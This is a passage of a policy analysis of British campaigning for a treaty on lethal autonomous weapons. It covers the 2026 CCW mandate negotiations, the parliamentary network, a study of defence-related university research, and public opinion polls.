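British ministers avoided the word "negotiations" that autumn. Doughty was asked whether the Foreign Office supported treaty negotiations in 2027, and the reply neither supported them nor ruled them out. In its working paper, the government praised the rolling text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations". It had hoped to say more at the CCW's annual meeting, but the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

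Support for a treaty had meanwhile grown. In 2018 UNA-UK counted 26 states in favour of a ban. In 2021 the coalition counted 69 in favour of a binding instrument, and in November 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130. The first figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because some governments that accept binding rules would not accept a complete ban.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

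The expert group finished its work in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its members agreed on elements including human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. States would decide what to do with it at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November.

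Britain set out its position at a preparatory meeting a few days later, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a transcript. The British delegate wanted "a new mandate that builds on the results" of the expert group, commands broad support and preserves the consensus. Britain left open whether the mandate should be to negotiate and whether the outcome should be legally binding. Russia wanted the group to remain a discussion forum. Austria, speaking straight after Britain, said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Either government could have accepted Britain's wording, but making consensus the priority gives an advantage to whichever state is most willing to break it.

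On 29 October the First Committee voted on a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against; Britain was not among them. A vote in favour did not commit a government to a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines.

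Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the next stage to consist of 25 days of talks in 2027, in three sessions, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). A protocol would be a new treaty attached to the CCW, binding on the states that accept it. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

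The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. A clear majority initially supported a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes to the text:

| When | The task proposed for the next stage | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Schialer's opening proposal |
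| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets now marked the main terms as disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
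| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Losing that word may have been the smallest loss, because UN bodies have "elaborated" binding treaties before. The General Assembly gave that task to the committee that drafted its convention on cybercrime. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's members agreed on neither the legal status nor the content of their instrument. Russia and the United States can contest both again, and each will have a veto.

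Løvold had reported in October that Stop Killer Robots regarded any mandate without a specified outcome as a "meaningless waste of resources" that states should reject. The conference adopted such a mandate anyway. The pro-treaty states conceded one point after another to keep the support of Russia and the United States, and under the consensus rule their only alternative was to leave Geneva with no mandate.

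Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and Løvold attributes the decisive objections to Russia and the United States, not to Britain. The result meets most of the aims Britain announced in September, since the CCW has a new mandate and its consensus is intact. But the final text contains much less evidence of the "meaningful progress" Britain had also asked for. If the government's case for the CCW is that it binds the main military powers, the November conference weakens that case, because two of those powers used the forum to avoid committing to any binding rules.

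### AI governance beyond weapons

The CCW deals only with weapons. States have addressed AI more generally elsewhere, including in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. UNA-UK has touched on this wider subject in its work on killer robots. In 2018 it argued that leading the way to a ban would support Theresa May's ambition, announced at Davos that January, to put Britain at the forefront of ethical AI.

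In 2022 the coalition considered where governments should make rules for AI. Ministers had been asked how Britain would respond to the challenges that military AI posed for global governance, and they listed the CCW, NATO, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The coalition welcomed the commitment to cooperate but thought the list was too short. It argued, in an analysis published by UNA-UK, that a government committed to a rules-based order must join every discussion aimed at global norms, including any on a treaty. The coalition also planned to give evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI.

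## Winning support among parliamentarians, scientists and the public

British ministers decide how the country votes in Geneva and New York, so the coalition has also tried to pressure them at home.

### Parliament

In the summer of 2021 the UK campaign set up an informal network of parliamentarians and their staff who were concerned about growing autonomy in weapons. Ten members agreed to be named publicly in UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons*. Five were MPs: Alyn Smith, Kenny MacAskill and Kirsten Oswald, all listed under the Scottish National Party, and Darren Jones and Mick Whitley of Labour. The other five sat in the Lords: Lord Browne (Labour), Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Baroness Hodgson (Conservative), Lord Desai (non-affiliated) and the Bishop of Oxford. Baroness Hodgson was the only Conservative on the list, although her party was in government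 at the time.

Members received commentary on international talks, briefings on British policy and invitations to events. They did not have to support a treaty or any other policy. UNA-UK did not explain why, but the advantage is fairly clear, since a government backbencher who would never defy ministers over a treaty could still accept a briefing. The drawback is that the membership list does not show how many members supported a treaty. Some clearly did, including Smith, who had called for a ban in the Commons in December 2020, before the network existed.

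Lord Browne's amendment to the Armed Forces Bill is the best-documented case of a briefing that reached a debate. On 1 November 2021 Clement-Jones questioned the defence minister, Baroness Goldie, who twice responded with the new phrase about context-appropriate human involvement. In UNA-UK's *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons*, the campaign interpreted her answer to mean that the MOD might now consider it appropriate, in some contexts, to have no human in the loop.

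Three weeks later, peers debated the amendment and used the campaign's analysis against the government. The amendment would have required a review of what AI in weapons meant for the armed forces, and of Britain's part in international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Several members of the network spoke. Browne then withdrew the amendment without a vote, so its level of support in the Lords is unknown. It is also unclear whether the campaign helped to draft it.

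The minister had promised further engagement, and some of the network's members met the minister and MOD officials after the Defence AI Strategy came out in 2022. Nine written questions followed that August and September. The amendment did not change the law, but it may have helped the members gain access to the minister and officials.

In autumn 2022 UNA-UK published the campaign's tally for the previous two years: over 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and 3 events. Those nine written questions made up much of the total. The campaign called this a "huge increase" in scrutiny and credited the network, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Some of the network's members would probably have spoken anyway. Clement-Jones had chaired the committee that criticised the MOD's definition in 2018, three years before the network began.

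The tally is also weak evidence of how far concern had spread beyond a small circle. When the all-party group on AI took evidence on autonomous weapons in September 2022, Clement-Jones was one of the chairs, and the Bishop of Oxford was a witness alongside two campaigners. But the witness list from the Big Innovation Centre also included a researcher from the company Rebellion Defence and a fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, so it was not one-sided.

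On 4 February 2025 Melanie Ward MP, who is not on the network's published list, chaired a roundtable on the proposed treaty. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law itself has no gap, a point that partly favours the government. Drew said the gap is in how states interpret the law, and that this has led to permissive uses. Alexander Kmentt, head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, warned that waiting for every power to agree would give the weapons time to reach terrorist groups. Panellists suggested that a willing state could sponsor talks outside the UN.

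In its account of the meeting, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the British position "very close" to the panel's. It named no government speaker and did not say how many parliamentarians came. Campaigners returned to Westminster for another roundtable that July.

### Scientists and engineers

Scientists can lend the campaign authority and refuse to help develop autonomous weapons. In 2018 UNA-UK signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. When UNA-UK announced its signature, over 230 organisations and 3,000 individuals had signed, including the founders of DeepMind, SpaceX and Tesla.

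The pledge is voluntary, and it restricts a charity that makes no weapons very little and a robotics laboratory more. In 2022 the campaign cited it when saying the tech sector "widely supports" new law. That claim is too strong, because signatories are self-selected and the list does not show how many engineers disagreed.

The coalition made a more technical argument in a November 2021 paper on the problems that arise over an autonomous weapon's life cycle. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots summarised it for the Defence Secretary the following month. The coalition argued that commanders could come to depend on flawed data-gathering and on systems with "fundamental unpredictabilities", problems it considered "unresolvable".

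"Unresolvable" is a strong claim, because engineers can often fix poor data. If a system has learned to recognise tanks only from summer photographs, for example, they can add winter ones. Unpredictability is harder to remove, because an enemy will deliberately present the system with situations that nobody tested it on. Tight limits on where and for how long a weapon operates reduce this danger.

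The AI researcher Stuart Russell argued for action in a lecture to the Lords on 18 October 2022, which the Lord Speaker hosted and Clement-Jones chaired. Russell then repeated the argument for a wider political audience on the PoliticsHome website. Two months after the lecture, the Lords agreed to hold the inquiry that Clement-Jones had suggested. The lecture may have helped, but Clement-Jones's standing in the House is at least as likely an explanation.

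### The universities study

The coalition began its campus campaign in September 2020 with Amnesty and Pugwash student groups at 13 universities, according to Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), one of the student campaigners. It then recruited student fellows to investigate what universities were researching. The coalition ran the investigation, and UNA-UK hosts the resulting report on its website.

In *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022) examined 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Between July 2021 and March 2022 they searched public sources, interviewed researchers and sent more than 15 freedom of information requests, none of which received a full answer. They chose the 13 institutions for their technical expertise and their links to the MOD and arms companies, so the findings do not describe British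 universities in general.

The team found 65 relevant projects and rated each by the risk that its results could become a "building block" of an autonomous weapon. It gave 17 of them the highest rating. The criteria for that rating were a purpose connected with weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming; the potential to make weapons more automated; and funding from the MOD or from a contractor with a record in military autonomy.

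Two projects at Cranfield University suggest that the top rating covers a wide range of work. In EuroSWARM, which received €434,000 from the European Defence Agency, researchers studied how a swarm of drones could divide up tasks and operate independently, which is plausibly a building block for autonomous weapons. The other was a £3.2 million MOD project on future combat vehicles, some of them uncrewed. It included sensors, but much of it concerned running gear, which helps both crewed and uncrewed vehicles cross rough ground.

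Some press coverage presented a risk of contributing to AI weapons as an actual contribution. Larkham (2023), in *Students at UK Universities Are Helping Develop Killer Robots*, reported that 26% of the programmes were "directly contributing to AI weaponry". The percentage is correct for 17 out of 65, but Griffiths and colleagues had explicitly declined to infer that all their projects were contributing directly to such weapons.

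It is harder to dispute their finding that none of the 13 institutions' research ethics policies mentioned autonomous weapons or military research. Only University College London had signed the Future of Life pledge, and even there they found two projects with defence partners that might eventually be relevant. A Cambridge roboticist who did not actively support autonomous weapons would still consider working with organisations linked to them if that kept the research funded.

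Griffiths and colleagues wanted universities to sign the pledge, assess the risks of dual-use research (work with both civilian and military applications), publish a database of funders and projects, and help lawmakers draft rules, but did not ask them to give up defence money. Manthorpe Rizatepe had noted that 20 German universities had promised to do only civilian research, but thought it more realistic to seek contracts that forbid funders from using the results in autonomous weapons.

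Most universities that responded conceded little. Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms" and pointed to humanitarian uses of its work on swarms. Southampton said it had always refused to design or develop weapons. Manchester and Strathclyde denied any part in making autonomous weapons or their components. Griffiths and colleagues accepted that none of the four did research primarily for such weapons, but objected that the universities had no adequate safeguards against later misuse. After pressure from its student council, Edinburgh went further and said it intended to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons.

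In October 2022 the coalition wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions. Few replied, according to Nico Edwards (2023), a contributor to the study, and student campaigners received either no response or references to existing ethics rules. The University of Cambridge has since set up a working group on the defence industry, but this seems to be a response to a different campaign, because two of the group's student members came from a task force that arose from a protest encampment.

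The obvious objection to the study is that much of the research it covers has civilian or defensive uses. Edinburgh's engineers and scientists described most of their work as "application agnostic" or benign. Juljan Krause, a doctoral researcher at Southampton, argued on King's College London's website that popular culture equates autonomy in defence systems with consciousness and bad intent, and that the work of building trusted systems is very different.

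Krause's complaint counts more against the name "killer robots" than against the study, which was about components. The point about dual use is stronger, because the coalition cannot say how many of its 65 projects will end up in a weapon. But a civilian purpose does not rule out a military use, since a swarm that searches rubble for survivors may need much the same software as one that searches for targets.

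Money may be a bigger obstacle than either argument. River Butterworth, a students' union officer at Nottingham (not one of the 13), told Larkham that doctoral students feared losing their funding. When Butterworth raised the subject with the university, it in effect asked how the students would pay for the engineering department.

### The public

Campaigners have mostly asked the public to write to politicians. UNA-UK's *Global Britain conference campaign plan on banning killer robots* sets out a plan that participants drew up at a conference of over 100 active UNA-UK members and supporters. They planned to email MPs, defence ministers and Britain's representative at the UN, and wanted each local MP to raise the question of how to define human control. Drone Wars' *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots* instead provides a draft letter for asking MPs to join the parliamentary network. Neither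 organisation appears to have published how many letters were sent or replies received.

Larger organisations ran the publicity stunts. In November 2021 Amnesty International and the global campaign released Escape the Scan, an Instagram and Facebook filter that imitated a weapon's facial recognition and movement sensors. Amnesty International UK announced that shoppers could try a large version for two weeks at Westfield Stratford City in east London.

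The global campaign also paid for opinion polls. Ipsos ran them in January 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21, asking the same question each time, according to its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Respondents read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The British results for 2018 are in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* includes a tweet in which the UK campaign gave a British figure for the last poll.

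Other pollsters have asked different questions. YouGov asked about a treaty, as Jordan (2013) reported in *'Killer robots' expected by 2033*. Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services* includes a question about weapons, and George Allison of the UK Defence Journal reported a poll on defence investment. The most detailed recent survey, in *Beyond Killer Robots* by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), compared six military uses of AI in nine countries.

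| Date | British sample | Subject of the question | British result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 (published) | Not given | Signing an agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons | 44% support, 27% oppose, 30% don't know |
| November–December 2018 | 1,001 | Use of lethal autonomous weapons in war | 54% oppose, 21% support |
| November–December 2020 | About 1,000 | The same | 56% oppose |
| May–June 2025 | 3,727 | AI weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement | 66% uncomfortable |
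| November 2025 | 2,052 | Investing in AI and autonomous systems | Majority support in every age group |
| January 2026 | 1,000 | An AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | Average 3.89 on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 |

The rise from 54% to 56% is well within the polls' margin of error, which is at least 3.5 percentage points either way. The 66% in 2025 does not show a further rise, because it measured discomfort, and people can be uncomfortable with a weapon without opposing it. The reasons people gave in 2018 are more useful to the coalition, because 77% of British opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, an objection that better technology would not remove.

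The 2018 Ipsos poll asked about using the weapons in war, not about banning them, but Amnesty International UK used it to argue that states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion". Someone might oppose using the weapons and still want Britain to develop them as a deterrent, or doubt that Russia would obey a treaty. When YouGov asked about a ban 13 years ago, supporters outnumbered opponents but were not a majority.

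The wording may have pushed answers in both directions. Reminding respondents that the UN is weighing the morality of a weapon suggests that something is wrong with it. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable, but Britain was the only one of the nine countries whose average fell below the midpoint. British respondents were more accepting of the other five uses, including AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. The support for investment in 2025 fits with this, because "autonomous systems" also covers machines that carry supplies or clear mines.

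About a quarter of the British sample in 2018 neither supported nor opposed the weapons. Jungherr and colleagues argue that most people know military AI only indirectly and judge it by more general attitudes. Across the nine countries they studied, believing that AI benefits society predicted acceptance of the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral objections to such weapons predicted rejection. If that holds in Britain, people's everyday experience of AI may change public opinion more than anything the campaign tells them about weapons.
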